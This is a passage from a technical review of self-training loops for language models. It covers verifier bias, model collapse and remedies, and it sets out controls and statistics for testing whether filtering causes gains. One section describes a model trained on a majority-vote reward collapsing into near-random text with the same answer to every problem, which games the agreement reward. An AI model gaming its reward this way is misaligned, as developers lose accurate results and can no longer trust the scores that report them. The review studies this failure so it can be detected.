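Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove that a similar pattern occurs in linear regression, where the model is a list of numbers estimated from data. They fit the model to some real data, have it generate new data, discard the points that a verifier rejects, refit the model on the rest, and repeat. The verifier has its own estimate of the true numbers, θc, and accepts any point close enough to what θc predicts.

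At first, filtering helps by reducing variance. The initial fit contains random error from the limited real data, and the verifier throws out many of the points that this error produces. But every round also pulls the model towards θc. If θₖ is the model after *k* rounds, then

average of |θₖ − θc|² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × (average of |θ₀ − θc|²) + sampling noise

for some ρ below 1. With ρ = 0.8, about 1% of the starting squared distance remains after ten rounds. The noise term disappears if the number of examples per round keeps growing.

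The formula measures the model's distance from the verifier's estimate, θc, rather than from the true value. If the two coincide, the model keeps improving. If the estimate is slightly off, the model improves for a while and then levels off or gets worse, and if it is far off, the model ends up worse than it started. A stricter cut-off gets the model to θc sooner but doesn't change where it ends up, so over many rounds it does not correct the verifier's bias.

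Yi and colleagues also tested this on a network that draws handwritten digits. They trained it on only 500 real images, then ran 40 rounds in which a second network, the verifier, picked the most realistic tenth of its drawings of each digit. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the drawings improved quickly and then levelled off at 21.2 on a measure where lower is better. A model trained on all 60,000 images scored 17.6. With weaker verifiers, the drawings levelled off earlier or even declined in quality, and without a verifier they deteriorated badly.

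These verifiers were outside the loop and had information that the model lacked. A self-training critic has only what the model has learned, and it changes whenever the model does, so the theorem does not cover it. Such a loop would presumably settle on what the model had already learned, or drift.

How much outside information would be enough? Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, give a surprisingly low answer. In their procedure, the model makes *k* attempts at every question in a fixed set, and a perfect check picks out a right answer wherever there is one. The questions with no right answer go to an outside source, such as a person, who has to answer only a share β of them correctly and needn't know which ones. Both kinds of answer join the training data from earlier rounds. With a suitably small weight on the outside answers, the model reaches an error rate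 of at most ε, with high probability, after

(ln(2/ε) + 2)/β + 1 rounds.

If the outside source is right only 10% of the time, 58 rounds are enough to reduce the error rate to 5%. With 10,000 questions, the guarantee requires about 174 attempts at each question in every round.

Amin and colleagues show that very poor outside answers are enough if the checking is perfect, but this is less reassuring for self-training than it sounds. The result assumes perfect checking, which leaves no unseen errors, so it assumes away the problem in the table above. The outside source must also get its 10% right on whatever questions are left, including those that remain after many rounds because they are hard.

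Repeated self-training can also improve a model and then make it worse without any filter. Wu and colleagues analyse linear regression in which each new model is trained only on the previous model's predictions for fresh inputs. Because there are fewer examples than unknowns, each new model keeps only part of the previous one, losing both noise and real signal. When the signal is strong, the noise disappears faster, so the first rounds help and later ones hurt.

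The turn appears in their formula with these illustrative numbers: twice as many unknowns as examples, noise with variance 2, and a signal of strength 1 along the one direction in which the inputs vary 25 times as much as in any other.

| Rounds of self-training | Error from noise | Error from forgetting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.04 | 0.04 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.14 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
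| 3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

All three analyses use simplified models, and none gives a number of rounds that a developer could apply to a language model. But they identify the critic's bias and the information lost in copying as separate reasons to expect a peak. Better filtering would help only with the critic's bias.

### Why SELF gained so little per round

SELF's first-round filter multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.85. If training had copied the kept data perfectly and the filter had worked equally well each time, accuracy would have gone from 30% to 44%, 59% and 73%. The actual scores on GSM8K were far lower:

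| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copying | 30 | 44 | 59 | 73 |
| First answers | 25.39 | 27.67 | 28.66 | 29.64 |
| After one revision | 28.28 | 29.34 | 29.87 | 31.31 |

The difference arises partly because the test questions are new. A model can reproduce 1,800 kept solutions without being able to solve many more problems of the same kind. The first row also starts higher because it uses the accuracy of revised answers to the training questions, but this explains less of the difference, and only a little of it. The rise from 30% to 44% may come partly from dropping hard questions. The later rounds used machine-written questions, some of them probably faulty, and the filter may not have kept its ratio of 1.85 on them.

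The revised answers are a better measure of what a round could achieve. Lu and colleagues observe that each new model's first answers are less accurate than the previous model's revised ones. Before the first round, for example, revision raised accuracy by 2.89 points, and training then raised the accuracy of first answers by 2.28. In the next two rounds, revision added 1.67 and 1.21 points, and training raised first answers by 0.99 and 0.98. SELF looks more like a loop that teaches the model to give its revised answer straight away than one that repeatedly cleans its data.

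Having more questions mattered more than repeating the process. When Lu and colleagues used all the questions in a single round, the model reached 28.40%, achieving about 70% of the total gain. Three rounds with the same number of questions added another 1.24 points. This is some evidence for iterating, but the gain is only about 16 more correct answers on a test of about 1,300 questions.

### Loops that level off

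Song and colleagues ran the loop on school maths with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap in accuracy between the kept answers and all answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The gap did not last longer in larger models, and training with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning did not prevent the fall. With multiple-choice judging, the gap was gone after one round.

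The same thing happens in the table of unseen errors, where the filter improves accuracy by 17 points in the first round, 4 in the second and 0 in the third. A gap of zero means that the critic no longer separates wrong answers from right ones, so some of the answers it keeps may still be wrong.

Even in the first round, a gain in accuracy can overstate how much a model has improved. The accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models rose by more than the gap allowed, because fine-tuning had also taught them to write answers in the format the scoring program required. Song and colleagues do not count learning the format as self-improvement.

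The answers also became less varied. Over the rounds, the model became more likely to get at least one right answer in a few attempts, but less likely to get one in many attempts. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 90% on one question and falls from 10% to 1% on another. Its average accuracy rises from 35% to 45.5%, but its chance of getting the second question right at least once in 32 attempts drops from 97% to 28%. This is a serious loss for a self-training loop, because a filter can only select right answers that the model still writes. Song and colleagues suggest that the critic fails to recognise rare correct answers, so the model settles on a wrong answer to some questions.

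### Loops that go into reverse

In some loops, performance drops sharply instead of leveling off. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the critic with a majority vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 32 attempts at each problem, and reinforcement learning rewarded every attempt that agreed with the most common answer. The model updated continuously instead of in separate rounds, so the labels changed along with the model.

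This worked about as well as training with the true answers on two of three collections of maths problems. The third and hardest was DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems. Accuracy on held-out tests rose just as fast there at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At 16 problems per step, the peak came roughly halfway through the first pass over the data. The same decline appeared on one of the easier sets after more than two passes.

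By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes a reward for agreement, because all 32 attempts earn the reward if they give the same answer, whatever the question. In the earlier calculation, undetected errors could multiply only if the model already made them, but here training produced a new error that the reward could not detect.

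Training on a small set of questions was safer than training on a large one. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of one maths competition, it soon gave nearly the same answer each time it tried a given problem. The reward reached its maximum, and learning stopped without a loss of accuracy. With thousands of new problems, the model can always increase the agreement among its answers, and the researchers suggest that this pushes it towards giving the same answer to every problem.

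R-Zero, a 2025 system, improved at first and then declined in later rounds. One copy of a model writes questions, and another learns to answer them by treating its own most common answer to each question as correct. The question writer is rewarded most when about half of the attempts agree, so the questions should get harder as the answering model improves. Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds in *R-Diverse*. The average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The 8-billion model lost much less, falling from a peak of about 54.7 to 53.1.

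Li and colleagues blame repeated questions. R-Zero penalises similar questions only within a batch, so the question-writing model can repeat old ones in later rounds. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they found that the share of new questions that repeated earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. Their version, R-Diverse, compares each new question with all previous ones. It also translates questions into short programs, so that problems with different stories but the same solution count as similar. With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in all five rounds, reaching a score of 52.6.

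R-Diverse still takes its labels from majority votes, so wrong labels alone can't explain why R-Zero declined. They may well have contributed, since repeated questions train the model on the same mistakes more often. These loops are also designed to keep the questions hard. The current model answered only 47% to 51% of each new set of R-Diverse's questions correctly, judged against reference answers from GPT-4o. The detectable errors in the earlier calculation nearly vanish after two rounds, but a loop that keeps raising the difficulty produces new ones every round.

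Self-training on ordinary text, with no questions or answers, also made models worse. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds in which OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters wrote a billion tokens and then continued pre-training on that text. The models started each text from nothing or from 3 or 64 tokens of real text. Average scores on six tests fell in every setting, by 0.9 to 1.5 points for the smaller model and 1.7 to 2.2 for the larger. Nakamura and colleagues call this model collapse. That is a strong term for losses of this size, though the decline was steady.

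They also tried a filter for one round with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping only the third of the texts that were most predictable to the model, least predictable, or in between. Training on the middle third gave an average score of 59.9, the same as before training, compared with 59.5 without a filter. So the filter may have prevented a small loss, but it brought no gain. This is weak evidence about critics that judge whether a text is true or useful, because the filter measured only predictability.

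Unlike Li and colleagues, Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between variety and performance. They measured the average similarity between whole texts, which could easily miss the kind of repetition that R-Diverse checks for.

### A loop whose labels improved

EasyRL is a counter-example. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the model 2,000 easy maths problems with correct answers and 18,000 harder ones without answers.

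1. The model trains on the easy problems with reinforcement learning.
2. It answers each hard problem more than once. If the answers agree, the problem and its answer join the training data.
3. If they disagree, the model reconsiders them, and the result is used only when the disagreement was small. The other problems wait for a later round.
4. The model trains on the new examples together with the labelled easy ones, and returns to step 2 with the problems that are left.

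Over three rounds, the labels on the hard problems became more accurate for both Qwen models tested. The 7-billion-parameter model's average maths score rose from 38.5 to 45.3, 46.6 and 50.6 over the three rounds. The final score was slightly above the 49.5 it reached when trained with true answers to all 20,000 problems, and training only on the 2,000 easy ones gave 43.3.

The third-round gain of 4 points is less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of it came from two competitions with 30 and 40 problems, on which the model solved six more in total. The rising label accuracy was also measured on all the hard problems, not just those selected for training. It shows that the model was improving, but the third-round training labels, which were for the problems the model had found most difficult, could still have been less accurate than those in the first round.

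Majority voting on DAPO collapsed, but EasyRL kept improving because it had true answers in every round, postponed the problems on which the model's answers disagreed, and set the labels before each round of training instead of updating them at every step. It also ran for only three rounds, and R-Zero was still at its peak after three.

### Restarts, trusted data and slower teachers

The calculation with unseen errors gives an idea of how much some common remedies can help. In the second pair of columns below, the developer retrains the original model each round on equal amounts of the kept answers from every round so far. In the third pair, 20% of each round's training data are correct answers from outside the loop.

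| Rounds | Newest data only: right | Unseen errors | All rounds pooled: right | Unseen errors | 20% trusted data: right | Unseen errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 14% | 77% | 14% | 82% | 11% |
| 2 | 81% | 17% | 79% | 16% | 88% | 11% |
| 3 | 81% | 19% | 80% | 16% | 90% | 9% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 17% | 92% | 8% |

Pooling slows the growth of unseen errors, because the older data contain fewer of them, but it also keeps more of the detectable errors. Trusted data can reverse the growth. Once the detectable errors are gone, a trusted share of about 10% is enough, equal to the share of right answers that this filter discards in each round. This holds only if the trusted answers cover the kinds of question where the unseen errors occur. Easy problems with known answers, as in EasyRL, may do little about errors that appear only on hard problems.

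SELF compares three training methods in a small experiment. Restarting from the original model and training on GPT-4's critiques and revisions plus the model's own data gave a score of 27.67%. Continuing to train the latest model on the same mixture gave 27.22%. Continuing to train it on only its own new data gave 24.87%, below the 25.39% the model scored before self-training. Lu and colleagues conclude that mixing data from all rounds is important.

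Their figures are better evidence for keeping trusted data in every round than for restarting. The 27.67% is exactly the score after one round, while three rounds gave 29.64%, so the comparison probably covers only the first round, when there was no data from earlier rounds to mix in. In that case, the weakest version was missing GPT-4's data, not data from earlier rounds. Restarting itself improved the score by only 0.45 points, which could be chance.

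Replaying the model's own older examples seems to help too. In R-Diverse, 30% of the training data came from earlier rounds, and leaving out these older examples lowered the final maths score from 52.6 to 51.2. Replay presumably keeps the model from forgetting earlier kinds of question, but it cannot correct a label that was wrong to begin with.

Another approach is to update the model that supplies the labels less often, or not at all. Shafayat and colleagues took majority answers from the original model once, before training, and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with constantly updated labels. The student can no longer change its own labels by becoming more consistent, so the worst outcome, giving one answer to every question, is no longer rewarded. In the calculation, a fixed teacher corresponds to staying at the first row, with 77%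 right and 14% unseen errors, so the errors do not spread but the labels never improve.

On-Policy Self-Training takes a middle course by slowly updating the teacher to match the student. This gives a developer more time to notice a problem, but the teacher will eventually pick up the student's errors.

Training on easier questions also delays the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues used only one third of the DAPO problems, those on which the original model's attempts agreed most. Making this selection requires no true answers. Accuracy held up through three full passes and came close to the accuracy from training on all the problems with true answers. The drawback is that the model gets no practice on the hard problems, where a developer may most want it to improve.

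### When to stop

Without correct answers to check against, a developer can detect a loop that has broken down, but can't reliably detect one that is slowly getting worse. In the DAPO experiment, the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped at about the time its accuracy collapsed, as did the distance between its output probabilities and those of the original model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Developers can track both during training with little extra computation. A sudden rise in either is a good reason to stop and go back to an earlier version, but the damage has usually begun by then.

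Other signs without labels are worth checking after each round:

- The model gives the same final answer to unrelated questions.
- Repeated attempts at a question become nearly identical, although the questions have not become easier.
- A growing share of the model's new questions repeat old ones, as in R-Zero.
- The filter rejects almost nothing and revision changes almost nothing, so another round would teach the model little.

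None of these would identify the peak in the first table of this section, where accuracy falls by only about a point between the second and fourth rounds. A rising approval rate does not help either. For linear regression, Wu and colleagues derive a way to estimate the best stopping round from the training data alone, but their method relies on the mathematics of that simple model.

A few true answers make it much easier to decide when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped when accuracy on them was highest. Accuracy on several other maths tests was close to its best at the same point. A set of that size is large enough to detect a collapse, but not a change of one point. If a model gets half of 174 problems right with one attempt each, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. SELF's second and third rounds gained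 about 1 point each, too little to distinguish from no gain with such a set.

The same labelled questions can also show whether another round is likely to help. Lu and colleagues propose stopping when revised answers are no more accurate than first answers, because the next round has nothing better to learn from. SELF could have continued under that rule, since revision still added 1.67 points after the third round. For a loop that relies on its filter, the equivalent test is whether the answers kept for a question are still more accurate than the full set of answers to it. Song and colleagues' results suggest checking this from the second round on.

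Accuracy over many attempts should be checked separately, because it can fall while accuracy on a single attempt is still rising. If the model no longer solves some labelled questions even once in 32 or 64 attempts, later rounds will have no correct answers to those questions to keep. A developer who intends to continue should then go back to an earlier version of the model or add correct solutions from another source, even if the average score is the highest so far.

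## Testing whether the filter caused the gain

A few hundred labelled questions can show whether a round of self-training raised the score, but not whether the filter caused the gain. In SELF's first round, the model scored slightly higher after training on the 1,800 answers its critic approved than after training on all 4,000. Besides differing in correctness, the approved set is smaller and may contain easier questions. Lu and colleagues made three passes over each set, so the model also received about 50 fewer updates when trained on the smaller one. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the score.

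### Six training sets

A developer can separate these causes by training six copies of the same model on different sets of examples, with the same settings and number of updates, and giving them all the same test. The sizes below are for a case like SELF's first round.

| Training set | Contents | What it rules out if the learned filter scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | All 4,000 answers | Filtering does more harm than good |
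| Random subset | 1,800 answers drawn at random | A smaller set is better in itself |
| Question-matched subset | A random answer to each question in the filtered set | The gain comes from keeping easier or more useful questions |
| Untrained critic | The 1,800 answers the model rates highest before critic training | Critic training was unnecessary |
| Learned filter | The 1,800 answers the trained critic approves | – |
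| Oracle filter | 1,800 answers that match the true ones | – (this is the ceiling) |

The question-matched subset deals with the easy-question effect. SELF wrote only one answer per question, so each kept question has only the answer the filter approved. The developer would have to generate a new answer to each of those questions and keep it whether or not it is right. SELF also has too few correct answers for the oracle set, only about 1,200 out of 4,000. The developer could generate more answers or cut the other small sets to 1,200. The developer would also need to check the answer key, because in earlier studies some answers marked wrong turned out to be right.

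*VeriSciQA* (2025), which presents a dataset of questions about scientific images, compares three training sets of 20,272 examples each. Unfiltered examples lowered the trained model's score by 0.37 points, examples that had passed a text-based filter raised it by 0.24, and examples that had also passed an image-based filter raised it by 2.05. Because the sets are the same size, size cannot explain these differences, though the mix of questions still could.

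*Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares training sets of different sizes, drawn from a stronger model's attempts at command-line tasks. Training on all 35,100 attempts gave a score of 56.0, and training on the 25,400 that passed a checker gave 56.4. Each score had a spread of about 3 points. Removing the failures may have helped about as much as losing data hurt, or neither may have mattered. Training on a random subset of 25,400 attempts would help to distinguish these explanations.

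The filter's yield is worth checking before training. In the video-game experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the loosest check, which tested only whether a project would build, accepted 887 of 888 attempts. Only 73 of those also passed the strict check. Training on everything the loose check accepted would effectively repeat the unfiltered arm.

### The share of the oracle's gain

If the learned filter beats the random subset, the next thing to find out is how much of the possible gain it achieves:

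share recovered = (learned filter − random subset) / (oracle filter − random subset)

Each term is a test score after training. A share of 0 means the filter did no better than random selection, and a share of 1 means it did as well as filtering by the true answers. Using the question-matched subset as the baseline gives a stricter measure because it excludes any benefit from choosing questions.

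In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of using correct answers to prune a model's solutions. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, wrote ten solutions to each GSM8K training problem. The researchers removed the wrong ones and fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of the rest, at most one per question. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on 2,000 unpruned solutions. The table gives the model's success rate on 500 test questions with one try and within 20 tries.

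| Training data | One try | Within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| 2,000 unpruned solutions | 45.1% | 71.6% |
| 2,000 pruned solutions | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| 2,000 solutions written by people | 45.5% | 83.0% |

Pruning raised the score with one try by about 7 points. Using 6,000 unpruned solutions instead of 2,000 did not help (44.6%). But correctness may not explain the whole difference. Solutions written by people were presumably correct too, yet they helped much less with one try. The pruned set also left out every question that Gemma had failed ten times.

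Costello and colleagues did not test a learned filter. If one had scored 49% on the same data, it would have recovered 53% of the oracle's gain, or (49 − 45.1) / (52.5 − 45.1). If each of the three scores had a standard error of 1 point, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 85%. With an oracle gain of only 2 points, the estimate would be useless. Estimating the share therefore requires precise scores and a task on which correct data clearly help.

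Published figures similar to this share may measure something else. Sick and colleagues report that On-Policy Self-Training (OPST) recovered 88% of the gain from a supervised version, averaged over three tests. But the supervised version used different questions, written by people, and the figure counts all improvement over the untrained model, including any that occurred without the filters. On MMLU alone, OPST achieved 84% of the supervised gain measured from the untrained model, but 72% measured from OPST without filters. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, OPST slightly outperformed the supervised version on average, so the supervised version is not an upper limit.

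Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, came closest to the full experiment, though they used majority voting instead of a critic. They trained three versions of Qwen3-8B for three rounds on solutions to the same stream of maths problems, 256 per round. The first version learned from its own solutions that agreed with the majority of eight attempts, and the second from its own solutions that matched the true answer. The third learned from solutions by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. On 60 AIME competition problems, the majority-vote version's accuracy changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three training runs. The true-answer version gained 1.8 points in its single run, and the version trained on the stronger model's solutions gained 13.0 to 15.8 points.

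The true-answer gain of 1.8 points is too small for a share of it to be meaningful, given how much the majority-vote results varied. It also suggests that even a perfect filter could have helped only a little on these problems. On an easier set, true answers raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points in all three runs, while majority voting changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. Voting's average effect was close to zero, although 91 to 95% of the voted answers were correct. Some of those runs had only 175 test problems, so the result is tentative.

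### Planted errors and an expert audit

Test scores don't show which errors pass the filter. A developer can find out by adding a known number of each kind of error to the answers before filtering, then checking which ones remain.

For random errors, the developer can use mistakes that the model makes only occasionally, a different one each time. Simple invented errors are a poor substitute because the critic may catch them far more easily than the model's real mistakes. If the filter accepts 20 of 200 planted errors, its false-accept rate for that kind of error is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 15%.

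Systematic errors are harder to plant. To test a shared blind spot, the developer has to put the error into the model itself, for instance by briefly fine-tuning it to halve numbers wrongly, and then run the whole loop. Writing "half of 12 is 8" into 200 solutions is not enough if the critic can halve 12. The developer can then compare how often the model makes the error before and after the loop to see whether the loop removed it or spread it.

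Two hundred copies of one error are also much weaker evidence than 200 different errors, because the critic will probably treat all the copies alike. The developer would learn more from twenty kinds of error with ten examples each, provided the analysis treats each kind as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of individual rewordings, since answers to different wordings of the same question are not independent.

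Sick and colleagues planted wrong answers only with the filters switched off. Repeating their test with the filters on would show how many of those answers the filters remove.

An answer key cannot detect faulty steps, so experts should also read solutions that reached the right answer. The sample should include solutions from the learned filter, the oracle filter and the rejected answers, and the experts should not know which is which. Two hundred from each would usually be enough to distinguish a faulty-step rate of 19%, about what Zheng and colleagues found on competition problems, from a rate of 10%. If the learned filter's solutions have fewer faulty steps than the oracle's, the critic is catching errors that the answer key cannot. The share recovered could then exceed 100%.

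### Other reasons for a higher score

Some rival explanations concern the test rather than the training data, and each needs its own check.

Costello and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly, including the format, so some of Gemma's gain may come from learning to format answers properly. Sick and colleagues largely avoided this problem. For multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, so they didn't have to extract an answer from its text. When the model wrote out its reasoning, they found no unreadable answers before or after training.

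Grading more leniently can introduce new errors. Some graders treat the last number in the text as the answer when no answer is marked. Xu and colleagues rejected this rule because it is close to random on unfinished solutions.

Song and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can inflate a model's apparent improvement by changing the length of its outputs. A limit on length can also hide an improvement. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the model trained by the stronger teacher copied that teacher's wordy style, and the share of solutions cut off before the end rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, so the most effective training method appeared to do the most damage. A developer should report the average length and the share of unfinished answers for every arm.

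Test questions may have leaked into a model's pre-training data, and machine-written training questions may reproduce them. Xu and colleagues checked their training problems against the test sets by identifier and by text. Text matching misses reworded copies, so the safest tests are newer than the model. AIME 2026 is new enough for Qwen3-8B, whose training data end in March 2025. Lee and Liang also used AIME 2026, but their other maths test was the Harvard-MIT tournament of February 2025, which could be in the Qwen3 models' training data. Leakage matters less when comparing arms, because they all start from the same model, but it still matters if the filter favours answers the model has memorised.

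**Choice of checkpoint or settings.** A developer who tries many versions and reports the best one will overstate the gain. If nine settings are equally good and each score has a random error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Lee and Liang reduced this risk by choosing checkpoints on separate validation tests. The setting they used, eight answers and five votes, also scored best on those tests for maths and code. For science, four answers and one vote scored best in validation, but that setting gained only 2.3 points on the final tests, compared with 5.6 for the setting they used.

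Of the settings Sick and colleagues compared, their defaults scored best on MMLU, the test that also showed their largest gain, so that gain of 10.2 points is probably somewhat too high. But the same settings raised the average score of a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 66.7% to 72.7%, so most of the improvement is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of settings.

### Sharpening

Training can also raise accuracy by sharpening, where the model gives its usual answer more often without solving new problems. A developer can detect this by measuring success with one try and within many tries, before and after training. If training raises the model's success on a question from 30% to 70% with one try, its success within 20 tries hardly changes, from 99.9% to nearly 100%, because it could already solve the problem. If success with one try instead rises from 0 to 10%, success within 20 tries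 rises from 0 to 88%.

Later rounds of *Think, Prune, Train* look like sharpening. Between the first and fourth rounds, Gemma's success with one try rose from 52.5% to 57.6%, while success within 20 tries stayed at about 83%. The first round had raised both, so the model may have learned to solve new problems then, although better formatting could have had the same effect. Training on unpruned solutions raised success with one try but lowered success within 20 tries by more than 4 points, so the model lost some problems it could solve before.

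A model can appear to gain new ability in this test by luck alone. Xu and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen3-8B twice, giving it 128 tries at each AIME problem each time. It never solved 25 of the problems in the first test, but solved seven of those in the second, each exactly once. Even if a model fails all 128 tries at a problem, its true success rate could be as high as 2.3%.

They therefore combined 11 evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 tries per problem, and tested whether each trained model's success rate was significantly higher. The untrained model had solved 22 of the 60 problems at most five times. Training with the stronger teacher significantly raised the success rate on 8 to 11 of these, depending on the run, while self-training did so on none to two. Filtering by true answers did no better than majority voting, so the filter's accuracy was probably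 not what limited self-training. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the difference between the teacher and majority voting was not statistically significant.

Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, the model trained on correct solutions gained 5.6 points. But on 106 problems that it had solved at least half the time before training, its success rate fell clearly below half. Repeated tests of the untrained model typically produced about eight such losses. These results come from three short rounds with one model, and they don't rule out that longer self-training could teach it to solve new problems.

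### Could SELF's gain be luck?

SELF's filter raised the score by 0.77 points, or about 10 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The standard error shows how much such a difference typically varies by chance. For two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *N* questions, treated as independent, it is

√((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *N*)

Accuracy was 26.90% without the filter and 27.67% with it, a gain of 0.77 points with a standard error of 1.7 points. The 95% range for the filter's true effect runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 4.2, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the filter had an effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take about 16,000 questions. Even then, a gain of 0.77 points would be only 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two.

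Both models answered the same questions, so a paired test is more precise. It compares them question by question, and only the questions on which exactly one model is right affect the result. If those make up a share *d* of the test, the standard error is about √(*d*/*N*):

| Questions only one model gets right | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 40% (independent models) | 1.7 points |
| 20% | 1.2 points |
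| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 2% | 0.4 points |

A difference of 0.77 points would reach two standard errors only in the last row. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to agree as closely as that row assumes. Even when Xu and colleagues ran the same untrained Qwen3-8B twice on 200 competition problems, always taking its most likely next word, between 4.5 and 8% of its answers changed between right and wrong. They traced most of these changes to the server processing many requests together. Pairing alone would therefore not make SELF's gain significant.

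Averaging several answers to each question helps more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question from noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the first kind, but that kind was larger in most of Wang's comparisons between models. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the standard error of a typical difference between two models is 6 points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with pairing and averaging.

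If averaging helped as much on GSM8K, it would cut a paired standard error of 1.2 points to between 0.3 and 0.6. The existing 1,319 questions could then be about as informative as 16,000 questions answered once. Rechecking SELF this way would take much less work than writing new questions.

Sampling more answers from the same two models can't show how much results vary between training runs. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as OPST's did on MMLU, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 1.1 points from training variation alone. A gain of 0.77 points would need about nine runs per arm to reach two standard errors. The three majority-vote runs on AIME varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With that much variation, the same gain would need nearly 80 runs per arm.

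Published error bars often leave out part of this variation. Lee and Liang's error bars include the variation between repeated evaluations of the same trained model, but not the variation from choosing different questions or training the model again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the correct standard errors would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

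### What the main studies controlled for

None of these studies trained a model on every set in the first table, so each supports a narrower conclusion than its overall gain might suggest.

| Study | Controls it ran | Controls it lacked | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Unfiltered data | Random and question-matched subsets, oracle filter, repeated training | No detectable effect of the filter |
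| Lee and Liang | Unfiltered data, a simpler prompt, separate validation tests | Random and question-matched subsets, oracle filter, repeated training | Filtered data did better in single runs, but the reason is unclear |
| Sick and colleagues | Unfiltered data, hints from other questions, planted errors without filters, repeated runs of the final version | Question-matched subset, oracle filter, planted errors with filters on | The filters probably help, but not necessarily by removing wrong answers |
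| Zhou and colleagues | Sets of equal size with a known share of correct programs | Learned critic | Correct programs make better training data than wrong ones |
| Costello and colleagues | Unpruned data of equal size, true answers | Learned filter, question-matched subset, repeated training | Pruning with true answers can help a small model a great deal |
| Xu and colleagues | True answers, stronger teacher, untrained model, repeated training for most versions | Unfiltered data, learned critic | Short self-training mostly sharpened the model, and the results of voting varied between runs |
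| Song and colleagues | Kept and unfiltered answers to the same questions, before training | A separate trained model for each set | Whether a critic can select better answers, not whether training on them helps |

A question-matched subset is the most useful missing control for a learned critic, and Lee and Liang's method would make it easy to add. They could take every question with at least one accepted answer, pick one of the model's eight answers to it at random, and train on those. If this gained close to the 8.4 points that the full filter gained in maths, the filter would be helping mainly by selecting questions. A much smaller gain would be good evidence that the model can judge its own answers well enough to improve its training data.
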